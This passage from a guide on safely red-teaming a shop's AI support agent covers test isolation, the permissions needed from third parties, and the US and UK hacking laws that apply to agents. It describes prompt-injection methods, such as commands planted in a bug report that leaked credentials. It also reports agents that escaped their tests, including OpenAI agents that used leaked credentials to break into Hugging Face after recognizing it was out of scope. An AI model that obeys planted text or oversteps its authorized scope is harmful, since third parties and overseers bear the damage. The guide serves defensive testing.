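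The Exchange's instruction keeps the test result valid. If the test agent has fewer tools than the real one, an attack that needs a missing tool will fail, and the shop will wrongly conclude that the real agent is safe. A different model version may resist attacks that would work on the production version. The Exchange also tells testers to send attacks through the whole system instead of directly to the model, so that the usual filtering and detection apply.

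Isolation protects people outside the test and lets testers try attacks that no responsible owner would allow on a live system, such as giving an attacker full control of the agent to see how far the damage spreads. OWASP's guide falls between the two positions. It recommends test environments that "closely mimic real-world deployment scenarios". Its heading "Real-World Test Environments" shouldn't be taken as permission to test in production, because the text below it is about designing an environment that resembles the real one.

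Testers can usually follow both instructions, because the Exchange's covers what the agent can request and which checks the request must pass, while the Alliance's covers where the request takes effect. In an isolated copy of the shop's system, the agent can have the same model, prompt, tools and $200 refund limit as in production. The refund tool can connect to a payment account that holds no money, and the email tool to a mailbox that the testers own. An attack then faces the same obstacles as it would in production, but its effects don't reach a customer.

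The instructions do conflict over credentials. If engineers copy the production configuration exactly, they also copy the live refund key and the address of the carrier's booking service. The copy looks isolated but can still spend money and send out drivers. The shop has to replace every live credential with one that has the same rights in a test account, and record each replacement so that readers of the report know where the test differed from production.

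Two techniques in the Exchange make this separation easier. It suggests that testers may need a dedicated interface that sends planted text along the same route as real untrusted data. It also recommends testing the checks on tool calls without the model, by sending crafted requests directly to the software that approves or rejects them. The shop can therefore test separately, without paying anyone, whether an attacker can make the agent request a wrongful refund and whether the approval software would let the request through.

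Isolation can still distort the test results. Many attacks take several steps, and the agent may need a booking confirmation before it takes the next harmful one. If the test system returns only an error, the attack ends early and appears less dangerous than it is, so the replacement service has to return realistic responses. It also can't reproduce checks unknown to the shop, such as the payment provider's fraud detection or a dispatcher who rejects odd bookings.

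The shop's agent could also conclude, like Mythos 5, that its surroundings are simulated, for example because the test system is full of invented customers. It might then behave better or worse than it would with real ones.

The Japan AI Safety Institute recognizes this limit and lets the team choose, for each attack scenario, between the live system, a staging environment (a copy used for final checks) and a development environment. If testing the live system is difficult, the team can use one of the others but should expect that the results may differ. Choosing by scenario is more practical than setting a single rule for the whole test. The shop could run all its refund attacks in a copy and use the live system only for a question that a copy can't answer.

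The institute's advice on live systems needs more caution. It suggests that the team may arrange to temporarily disable some protective measures, exclude the test from monitoring, or suppress alerts, because attacks can trigger many of them. These changes would make the test less realistic, and disabling protections on a live agent would leave real customers exposed. Excluding the test from monitoring or suppressing alerts could hide an escape of the kind that the UK AI Security Institute's general monitoring caught. A team can instead label the test traffic in the logs, so that staff can filter it and still monitor it.

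The environment in the tests with Irregular was meant to be isolated but was not. Someone therefore has to check, before the agent starts, whether the test system can reach the outside world, and watch for connections during the test.

Testing software won't do this for the team. PyRIT is Microsoft's open-source tool for sending attacks to AI systems and scoring the responses. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* explains that Microsoft designed it to test behavior that comes from the model, "not to execute or control real autonomous agents". PyRIT has no built-in way to call tools or to check that a system enforces its limits. If testers point it at the shop's live agent, the agent will still make its own tool calls, and the shop's software will have to stop them.

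### What a test team must add

| Guide | Authorization | Environment | Irreversible actions | Rollback and stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | "Necessary permissions from stakeholders", unexplained in the list | Test environments that resemble deployment | No entry in the list of rules | "Rollback capabilities", unexplained in the list; escalation and emergency procedures |
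| Cloud Security Alliance, as summarized | No permission step in the four phases | Protected or isolated | No step in the four phases | No clean-up phase; measures time to containment |
| OWASP, AI Exchange | Scope must fit compliance and risk requirements; no approver named for agent tests | Same tools, permissions and configuration as production | A factor in ranking findings | No procedure in the general approach or the section on agents |
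| Japan AI Safety Institute | Management decides; testers follow third-party terms and notify affected organizations | Live, staging or development, chosen for each scenario | Parties discuss how far they can restore the system; confirmation levels can avoid the final step | Stop/go criteria without examples; close temporary accounts and restore defenses |

The Japanese guide is the best starting point for a set of rules, even though the Alliance's is the one that deals specifically with agents. The shop could take its approval process, confirmation levels and stop/go criteria from the first, and its attacks from the second. It would still have to write several terms itself:

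- **Consent from tool owners.** The payment provider and the carrier should agree to the test, or the shop should disconnect the agent from their live services.
- **A list of actions.** For each tool, the shop should record whether it can reverse the effect, offset it, or do neither, and choose the confirmation level accordingly.
- **Totals.** The caps on money, messages and bookings should also cover automated checks after the engagement.
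- **Stop conditions.** Each should name an event that staff can recognize without interpreting the agent's motives.
- **Proof of isolation.** Before the first attack, someone should confirm that the test system holds no live credentials and cannot reach outside addresses.
- **Clean-up of the agent's effects.** The team should compare its log of tool calls with the records of the payment provider and the carrier, then cancel bookings, correct customer records and contact anyone who received a message.

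A shop that hires a specialist still needs these terms. OWASP also publishes *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, which helps buyers distinguish serious testing of tool-using agents from services that only try to make a model break its rules. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers struggle to tell the two apart. A vendor may therefore want to prove its skill with a real withdrawal or email. OWASP's description of the criteria mentions governance but not side effects or clean-up, so the shop should ask each vendor how it would prove that the agent can be made to issue a wrongful refund without actually paying one.

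## Whose permission does a test need?

The shop can sign only for its own systems. It can find the other owners whose permission a test needs by following one tool call from the model to its effect. Suppose a tester, posing as a customer, tries to make the shop's agent send a courier to an address that has no order:

1. The shop's software runs on servers that belong to a cloud host. It adds the tester's message to the agent's instructions and sends both to the company that provides the model.
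2. The model replies with a tool call that requests a collection, using a name and address from the customer database.
3. The shop's software passes the request to the carrier with the shop's key.
4. The carrier accepts the booking and assigns a driver.
5. The driver arrives at the home of someone who has nothing to collect.

The shop is the system owner, so it can authorize attacks on its own software. The cloud host supplies the machines. The model provider receives the text of the attack, and its monitoring may be unable to distinguish the test from a real attempt to misuse the model. The carrier is the tool owner.

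The data owner is harder to identify. The shop decides how its staff and software use the customer database, but customers gave their addresses to receive parcels, not to help with a security test. The driver and the person who answers the door have no contract with the testers and probably don't know a test is under way.

A shop that buys its model through a reseller may need permission from both the reseller and the developer. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to models from many developers through a single interface. Its *Red Teaming* page requires prior approval for any red teaming, including prompt injection, because most of the model developers' terms do not support it.

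### Why the right to use a service isn't enough

The shop pays for most of these services and may use them all day, but the carrier agreed to deliver parcels for a fee, not to receive false bookings. The shop can't give the testers a right it doesn't have, so its signature on the rules of engagement doesn't give them the carrier's permission.

A test can also misuse a service without attacking it. If planted text makes the agent email a customer a link to a false login page, the email provider's servers work normally, but the provider has delivered a phishing message. Microsoft applies its testing rules even when a customer only launches a test from Azure, its cloud service, against systems hosted elsewhere. The rules forbid using Microsoft's services for phishing or other social engineering against anyone else, even if the customer authorizes it.

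Security testers with signed authorization can still be arrested if the party that signed doesn't own the target, as two testers were in 2019. Iowa's state court administration had hired their employer, Coalfire, to test the security of court buildings, including physical entry. On the night of 11 September, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn got into the Dallas County courthouse and set off an alarm. They showed the sheriff's deputies a letter of authorization, and a court official confirmed it by phone. The sheriff had them arrested anyway, because the courthouse belonged to the county and, in his view, the state had no right to let anyone break into it.

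Prosecutors charged both men with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020. The men sued, and in January 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000. No court decided whether the state could authorize the entry. The court administration also said it hadn't expected the testers to force their way into a building, so the two sides had misunderstood each other about the scope of the test, much as Anthropic and Irregular later did about internet access.

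The court administration used the courthouse every working day, as the shop uses the carrier's booking interface. The shop should therefore ask each person who signs whether their organization owns the system and whether they are authorized to approve an attack on it. The carrier's sales representative can probably offer a discount but may not be authorized to approve bookings that waste a driver's time.

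### What cloud hosts allow

The three largest cloud hosts let customers test their own systems without asking first. Microsoft stopped requiring approval for tests of Azure resources in June 2017. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires no approval for penetration tests against or from resources on the customer's own account. Google's customers don't have to contact the company either, according to its *Cloud Security FAQ*.

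These permissions cover only the customer's own resources. AWS doesn't let customers assess the underlying AWS services, and its *Vulnerability Reporting* page allows testing without prior approval only on listed services. Google requires that a test affect only the customer's own projects, and its acceptable use policy forbids using the cloud to violate other people's legal rights. Microsoft tells outside testers to get explicit written authorization from the resource owner and says it doesn't grant this on the customer's behalf. None of these policies gives the shop permission to test its carrier's or payment provider's systems.

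Microsoft's full rules of engagement encourage testers to try to break out of "AI system boundaries", which includes getting around the restrictions in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Testers may do this only in their own accounts or on systems they are explicitly authorized to test. If they find a weakness in one of Microsoft's online services, they must report it and take it no further than an initial proof.

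Microsoft also forbids testers to use credentials that aren't their own, including publicly leaked ones. OpenAI's agents used such credentials to get into Hugging Face. If the shop's agent found a stranger's key in an email and tried it during a test on Azure, the agent would break this rule whatever the shop had signed. Anyone who accidentally reaches data they have no right to see must stop immediately, tell Microsoft and delete the data.

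Microsoft may interrupt a test that follows all the rules, because its automated abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate work. It advises customers to keep their authorization documents at hand so they can respond quickly. An interruption is a bigger problem with an agent than with a port scan, because the agent may have issued a refund but not yet marked the order as refunded. Staff who see the order might then pay the customer again.

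Whether a test needs approval can also depend on what the exercise is called. AWS has a separate category of "simulated events", which includes red team exercises, capture-the-flag exercises, simulated phishing and malware testing. Customers must submit a request describing the plan and its risks for any of these. A test of the shop's agent could count as a penetration test, which needs no approval, or as a red team exercise, which does. If the agent might send deceptive emails, the shop should submit the request.

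Some services don't allow customers to do security testing. AWS's *Load and penetration / security testing policies for Connect Customer* covers its product for running contact centers, where a shop might well put a support agent. AWS does not support customer penetration tests there because of the risk of damage. It allows load tests, which check how a system handles heavy traffic, if the customer gets written approval at least two weeks ahead, tests between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m., and names an emergency contact. Even then, the customer is responsible for any damage to AWS, its other customers or outsiders. A host's approval therefore protects the shop from account suspension, but not from a claim by someone the test harms.

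### What model providers allow

Testing an agent usually means sending hostile text to its model, and model providers restrict that. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to bypass the guardrails in its products without the company's prior authorization. Its two examples are prompt injection and jailbreaking (persuading a model to produce output that it is supposed to refuse). A separate section, on breaking into computer systems, allows security testing with the system owner's authorization or within a bug bounty program. But that exception is worded to apply only to its own section, so it doesn't clearly lift the ban on prompt injection.

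The shop can reasonably argue that its test falls outside the ban, because its testers are trying to get around the shop's own rule that a refund needs a qualifying order, which Anthropic didn't write. But the planted text may also have to overcome the model's resistance to instructions hidden in data, which Anthropic could fairly call one of its guardrails.

The shop shouldn't rely on its own reading of Anthropic's rules, because Anthropic monitors for violations and can limit or suspend a customer's access. A suspension could take the live support agent offline along with the test. The shop could settle whether the test is allowed by sending Anthropic a short description of it and getting a written reply.

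Users doing security work can also apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for access with adjusted safeguards. This access matters more for the attacker's side of a test. If the shop hires a vendor whose automated attacker runs on Claude, the vendor may need it to carry out the attacks, and the shop should ask to see the approval.

As of October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". But OpenAI's developer guide, *Safety best practices*, recommends that developers red-team their own applications. The two are consistent if "unsolicited" refers to outsiders who test OpenAI's products uninvited, and not to developers who test what they have built.

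A consultancy the shop hires falls between these cases, because the shop has asked for the test but OpenAI hasn't. The developer guide supports the shop's position, but a general recommendation doesn't waive a specific prohibition. Here too, the shop should check the current policy and then get the provider's answer in writing.

### What payment processors and other tool owners allow

Stripe, a payment processor, says in its developer documentation that its services agreement prohibits testing in live mode with real payment details. It supplies test keys and test card numbers, which move no money. The prohibition also restricts refund tests, because a live refund has to reverse a live payment. If testers made that payment with their own card, they would break this rule. Refunding a customer's order instead would involve someone who hasn't agreed to the test. A shop that uses Stripe should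 therefore test refunds with a test key.

Other tool owners permit tests but want to approve each one. Guidewire's *Rules of Engagement* apply to customers who test the security of its insurance software. Guidewire must approve the test plan before work begins, and changing the schedule may require a new form and approval. The customer must stop immediately if Guidewire asks, confirm by email that it has stopped, and promptly report any vulnerabilities it finds.

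A carrier could use similar terms but would need to add some of its own. Guidewire's customers test Guidewire's software, whereas the shop's testers would be attacking the shop's agent, and the carrier would only carry out the bookings that result. The carrier therefore needs to know how many bookings could arrive, how its dispatchers can recognize them, and who pays for a wasted journey.

If a carrier publishes no rules on testing, the shop can't treat that as permission. Most companies that take bookings have probably never considered whether an attacker might tell a customer's AI agent to make a booking, and the agent might obey. The shop should ask the carrier, and if it gets no reply, it should disconnect the agent from the carrier's live service for the test.

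### Bug bounties as standing permission

A bug bounty program is a company's public offer to pay people who find security flaws in its systems. A vulnerability disclosure program invites reports but may pay nothing. Both can give standing permission, so anyone who follows the published terms may test without signing a contract. Many include a safe harbor, the company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

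These promises have not always covered AI. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of general-purpose models offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that their policies often discouraged such work. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in the same month, protects people who look for technical flaws in the company's websites and applications, but excludes adversarial testing of its models, social engineering and third-party systems.

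HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs for other organizations, announced a safe harbor for AI research on 20 January. An organization that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report people who test its AI systems in good faith, even if they bypass technical protections. It also exempts them from terms of service that would interfere with the research. If someone else takes legal action against them, the organization will, if asked, take steps to make it known that they acted in good faith.

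The last promise is useful, but it also shows the limit of the protection. The statement says that the organization can't authorize research on third-party AI systems and that it doesn't bind third parties. If the shop adopted the statement, a researcher who tricked its agent into booking a courier would be safe from the shop but could still face a claim from the carrier.

GitHub's safe harbor doesn't bind other companies. So when a report to its bug bounty program affects another company, GitHub passes on details of the research only after that company has promised not to take legal action against the researcher.

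Programs also differ on who decides what counts as good faith. Anthropic reserves that decision for itself. HackerOne says the organization and the researcher should try to agree, and should look to common practice if they can't. It also says an organization may not withdraw a safe harbor retroactively. A safe harbor doesn't widen a program's scope, so a researcher still has to check that the agent is on the list of systems open to testing.

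HackerOne's definition of good faith requires researchers to work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", which is harder when they test an agent than when they test a website. Someone testing a website can see roughly what a request will do, but someone writing to the shop's agent from outside can't see which tools it has or whose accounts they use. If the shop wants outside researchers to test its agent, it should give them a copy connected to test accounts and keep the live agent out of scope.

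### The Novee tests

Permission is much easier to get when one company owns most of the chain. In 2026, Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, tested this kind of case by attacking coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the companies' own code repositories. According to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, a set of notes on his talk, he chose the companies that build the agents so that nobody could claim not to know how such systems work.

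The choice also reduced the number of outside parties involved. When Meged attacked Anthropic's agent in Anthropic's repository, Anthropic was both the system owner and the model provider, and the credentials at risk included its own. It could therefore judge most of the effects itself. GitHub was still involved because it hosted the repository.

Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes how Meged put commands into what looked like an ordinary bug report. The agent read the report, got the commands approved because they looked safe, ran them, and posted the output publicly. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that an attacker could steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic's interface this way. Google rated its advisory on the flaw in its own agent 10.0, the highest possible severity score.

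Anthropic paid bounties over several rounds of Meged's findings, although its disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of models. One explanation is that the findings weren't about the model. Meged says prompt injection only delivered the attack, and that the flaws were in the surrounding software, which approved a command in one step and published its output in another. Researchers planning similar work should ask before relying on that distinction, because a bounty shows that a company welcomed the report but not that it had permitted the test.

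Meged also thinks bounties encourage companies to treat each finding as a separate, closed case. Each of Anthropic's fixes blocked one route, and he then found another through the same weak point. The terms of disclosure programs may add to this problem. Anthropic asks researchers to exploit a flaw no further than needed to prove it exists. This is sensible on a live system but makes it hard to follow an attack through every later stage. A shop that wants to know how far an attack on its agent could spread needs a test system and a contract with named testers, in addition to any bounty program.

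### People who cannot be asked

The shop can ask its carrier for permission, but it can't realistically ask every customer who might receive a test email. It doesn't know whom to ask, because the agent may email the wrong person. If it warned all its customers that some messages might be fake, they would have reason to distrust its genuine ones.

The safest conclusion is that a test must not be able to reach people who haven't agreed to it. The owner's consent distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in. A customer who receives a deceptive email without having consented has been deceived, even if the testers meant well and had a contract with the shop. The GitHub maintainer whom an agent pressured during the UK AI Security Institute's runs was in the same position, since nobody had asked for their consent.

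The shop's customers have agreed to receive messages about their orders. That agreement doesn't cover a message shaped by an attacker, even though companies send people unexpected messages all the time. Employers send their staff simulated phishing emails without warning each person, but an employer controls the accounts involved and can explain the exercise at work the next day. The shop has no comparable authority over its customers.

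A test mailbox usually shows whether the agent will send the message just as well as a real customer's mailbox would. If the shop also wants to know how people would react, it can recruit volunteers. The argument for testing on a customer would be strong if the shop could find a weakness no other way, because the live agent already writes to thousands of customers. A missed weakness could hurt many of them, while one odd test email would hurt hardly anyone.

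The email tool's software should therefore deliver only to a fixed list of test mailboxes whose owners have agreed to receive whatever arrives. Courier bookings need a similar list of addresses. The carrier can agree for its dispatch service and arrange matters with its drivers, but it can't agree for the people who live at a collection address, so the list should contain only the shop's own premises.

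### An authorization table for the shop

The shop can put all of this into a table with one row for each of the agent's powers. Every row involves the cloud host and the model provider, so the shop should attach their current terms and any written replies to the table as a whole.

| Power | Who must agree | Document needed | Conditions | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email a customer | The shop, the email provider and the owners of the test mailboxes | Signed rules of engagement; the provider's approval if its terms restrict simulated phishing; written consent from mailbox owners | The software delivers only to listed mailboxes, and no message contains a real customer's details | End of the test, or earlier for any mailbox owner who withdraws |
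| Refund up to $200 | The shop's head of finance and the payment provider | Signed rules with a cap on the total; the provider's terms for test mode, or a written exception for a live payment | The agent holds only a test key, unless the provider has granted the exception | End of the test, when the shop cancels the key |
| Edit a customer record | The shop, through the manager responsible for customer data | Signed approval that lists the records | The agent can open only invented records, with contact details that the shop controls | When the shop deletes the invented records |
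| Book a courier | The shop and the carrier | Written consent from someone with authority over the carrier's booking service | The agent uses the carrier's test interface, or the carrier marks each booking and cancels it before dispatch; all addresses belong to the shop | The date the carrier sets, or any change to the agreed schedule |

An entry that the shop can't complete tells it which tool to disconnect.

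Permission can also lapse before its expiry date, because the carrier consented to tests of a particular agent doing particular things. If the shop gives the agent a new tool, raises the refund limit or switches to another model, it should check whether the existing consents still cover the test. It should do the same when a provider changes its terms, and keep a dated copy of the terms that applied on each day of testing. Anthropic, for instance, can change its disclosure policy at any time, but it judges each report by the version in force when the researcher disclosed the flaw.

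## When does an unauthorized action in a test break the law?

A tester who has a shop's permission can still end up on someone else's computer, because the AI agent chooses the final action. No US court has decided whether the people behind such a test have committed a crime. A conviction would probably be hard to get, because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who enter a computer intentionally. A civil negligence claim seems more likely to succeed. Other duties, such as reporting a data breach, can apply even if nobody meant any harm.

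### What the US hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, covers any "protected computer", which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and victims can sue. Most disputes concern access, authorization, intent or damage.

Access means entering a computer system or a particular part of one. The Supreme Court used this meaning in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a case about a police sergeant who searched a license-plate database for money. He was allowed to use the database for police work, and prosecutors argued that he exceeded his authorized access by using it for something else. The Court held that people exceed authorized access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or folders, and that a bad reason for looking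 at permitted information isn't enough. It compared authorization to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether a contract can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

Under this ruling, a false booking during a test probably doesn't exceed authorized access, because the shop's key gives it access to the carrier's booking interface. The booking may still breach the carrier's terms. The answer could change if the agent used the key to read other companies' bookings.

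A system's owner can also withdraw permission. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook through the accounts of users who had agreed. It continued after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that this later access was unauthorized. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the users' consent didn't override Facebook's refusal. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use isn't enough alone. A carrier that forbids test bookings in its terms of use therefore has a contract claim. If it also tells the shop in writing to stay off its systems, it may have a claim under the CFAA as well.

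The provisions most relevant to a test differ in the state of mind that they require:

| Provision of section 1030 | State of mind about the access | What else a prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentional, either without authorization or exceeding it | The person obtained information |
| (a)(5)(A) | No access required; the person knowingly transmits code or a command | The person intended to cause damage without authorization |
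| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional and without authorization | The person recklessly caused damage |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional and without authorization | The access caused damage and loss, whether or not the person foresaw them |

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, while negligence means failing to take reasonable care. Under (a)(5)(B), recklessness meets the mental-state requirement for causing the damage but not for the access that comes before it.

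Damage means impairment of the integrity or availability of data or a system. Deleting records qualifies. Copying them may not, but it counts as obtaining information, which is enough for (a)(2).

Victims who sue must prove that someone violated the statute, so the same intent requirements apply, but under the lower civil standard they need only show that each was more likely met than not. They usually also need at least $5,000 in losses within a year, which can include the cost of investigating. They cannot sue under the statute for negligent software design, even if a badly built agent harmed them.

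### Whose access is it when an agent logs in?

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first case in which a federal appeals court applied the CFAA to an AI agent, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store and sued in November 2025. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge gave Amazon's refusal more weight than the users' permission, as in *Power Ventures*.

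The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity's assistant takes screenshots and sends them to the company's servers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded from this that the user was accessing Amazon's computers with Perplexity's help.

The assistant couldn't be responsible, because the statute applies to persons. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory would expose ordinary users to prosecution, so they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favor. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a brief in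 the case, considers the result legally and technically correct.

The ruling concerns only the meaning of "access" on the facts before the court. It does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for the assistant's actions. The judges added that Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service. They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so the case has returned to the district court.

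On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, as Yona reports. Amazon argues that the ruling weakens website owners' control over potentially destructive agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The court doesn't appear to have published a decision on the request. Some advice from before August is out of date. For example, Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) came out five days before the ruling and treats the injunction as a guide to how courts may handle agents.

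Unlike Perplexity's assistant, the shop's agent runs on the shop's servers and sends bookings straight to the carrier with the shop's key. A court following the same reasoning would probably treat the shop as the one accessing the carrier's computers. The model provider would be closer to Perplexity's position, because it returns instructions without contacting the carrier. But in a comment on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman points out that a provider that does enough to help its users could become the relevant actor, and nobody yet knows how much help is enough.

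### When a test of one company reaches another

Suppose the shop hires a security company to run an attacking agent against the shop's website. The agent finds a carrier employee's password in a public code repository and uses it to log in to the carrier's staff portal. The shop authorized a test of its own systems, but the carrier did not authorize any test, and no person chose the portal as a target.

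The carrier could easily show that the access was unauthorized. The shop can't authorize access to the carrier's portal, and finding a password in public doesn't give anyone the right to use it.

It would also have a good argument that the security company was the one accessing the portal. If the agent is a tool, the person using it accesses the computer, so the reasoning that helped Perplexity would count against the tester. It is less clear who accesses the computer when a developer's model runs on another company's test machines. A court could look at who set the task or at whose machine made the connection, and those may be different companies. California's computer-access statute avoids part of this problem because it also covers a person who causes the access.

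Intent is the main obstacle to prosecution. The case for prosecution often starts with the Morris worm, a program that graduate student Robert Morris released in 1988 and that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines across the early internet. An appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction in 1991, even though he hadn't meant to cause damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, asks how the Hugging Face attack differs, since the worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab.

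In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) also cite *Morris*, along with *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court found that a car owner had adequately alleged intent after a remote software update did unintended damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it turns off a capable model's safeguards, tells the model to exploit software flaws, and leaves it some connection to the internet.

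Neither case quite fits. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the car. Both were mistaken about what would happen next. The security company didn't mean its agent to enter the carrier's portal at all, and recklessness about damage doesn't amount to an intention to enter.

A prosecutor could reply that the company told the agent to break into computers, and it did. But the company had permission to break into the shop's website, and intending to enter a system with permission differs from intending to enter one without it. A prosecutor might instead rely on the agent's written reasoning, since METR found that OpenAI's agents recognized that Hugging Face was out of scope. If those agents had been employees, their employer could have been liable for what they did. Law professor Gabriel Weil says in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack,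 who is legally responsible?* that the law treats an AI agent very differently from an employee, at least for now.

American agency law, which governs when one party is responsible for another's acts, supports the same conclusion. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that a leading summary of this law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats a computer program as its user's instrument. A company therefore can't excuse itself by saying its agent acted independently. But an instrument has no intent that a prosecutor could attribute to the company. The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity* doesn't settle this point, because it concerns only access.

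Treating the company as the agent's accomplice wouldn't help prosecutors much, because accomplices must deliberately take part in a crime, as Just Security explains. Prosecutors could also argue willful blindness, but they would have to show that the company believed unauthorized access was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. That might cover a tester who suspects that a network is open and tells staff not to check, but probably not one who forgot to check.

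Lawyers disagree about how likely charges are. In Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, former federal prosecutor Michael Zweiback says the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to call the 2026 breaches intentional. FBI director Kash Patel has suggested focusing on people who build models to commit crimes. An executive order signed on 2 June, before the breaches became public, tells the Justice Department to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but it can't change what prosecutors have to prove.

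Alston & Bird considers a nearly identical case, in which a security agent with permission to test one environment gets into someone else's. The firm thinks intent would be much harder to prove than if a person had ordered the attack, unless the operator had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly granted excessive permissions. If a monitor shows the agent inside the carrier's portal and staff let it continue, they would find it hard to argue that the access after that point was accidental, so a stop condition protects the testers as well as the carrier.

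### Civil claims without an intentional break-in

A negligence claim doesn't require anyone to have intended the access. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, explains that a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take sensible precautions, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law recognizes. The carrier could argue that a careful tester would have blocked every address outside the shop's systems. It might have more trouble showing a recognized kind of harm, because many US courts limit negligence claims for purely financial loss.

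Foreseeability is getting easier to prove. Law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by eNCA, thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but later defendants won't be able to. Anyone whose agent escapes a test after July 2026 will have trouble arguing that the escape was unforeseeable.

Some lawyers favor strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. Supporters can argue that the company chooses to run the dangerous test and profits from it, while the carrier had no say. Opponents would hold the company liable only if it was careless, since some escapes may be unavoidable. Product liability is another possible basis for a claim, and in 2025 a federal court in Florida let such claims proceed against the maker of a chatbot. It fits a released product better than an experimental model that a company has never sold.

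Under a recent California law described by Alston & Bird, a defendant in a civil case can't avoid liability just by saying that the AI acted autonomously. The carrier would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

Several lawsuits against OpenAI may produce the first answers. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, has sued under California's computer-access statute and its Unfair Competition Law. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants the court to bar new models that lack safeguards approved by a third party. Hugging Face said in the summer that it wouldn't take legal action for the time being.

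California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming unfair competition and a public nuisance, which is interference with the public's rights. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. The state also alleges, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, that OpenAI detected an escape within minutes during a September training run, but the run continued for two hours before anyone intervened. California wants an injunction and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves.

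OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. A victory for California wouldn't settle whether OpenAI broke the CFAA, because the state's claims don't depend on that law.

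Two senators want to change the federal statute. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced in October. It would make operators liable if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and didn't take reasonable precautions. Congress hasn't passed the bill, but its wording suggests that the sponsors doubt the current statute covers these cases, because it requires intent.

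### What protects good-faith research?

In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline CFAA charges against people doing good-faith security research. The policy covers someone who accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The person must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to make that kind of device or service safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner doesn't count as good faith.

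The policy is only guidance for federal prosecutors. It doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop the carrier from suing, and a defendant can't enforce it in court. It also fits an escaped agent badly, because the security company entered the carrier's portal by accident and wasn't trying to fix a flaw there. A laboratory that measures how well a model attacks other systems has the same problem. The policy is most useful to an independent researcher who probes the shop's agent without a contract, if they take care not to harm customers.

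In the United Kingdom, liability under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also depends on what people intend and know. Section 1 makes it an offense to make a computer do something with intent to gain access that the person knows is unauthorized. The intent doesn't have to concern a particular computer, so having aimed at a different machine isn't a complete defense. But testers who believe that their agent can reach only simulated targets don't know that any access is unauthorized.

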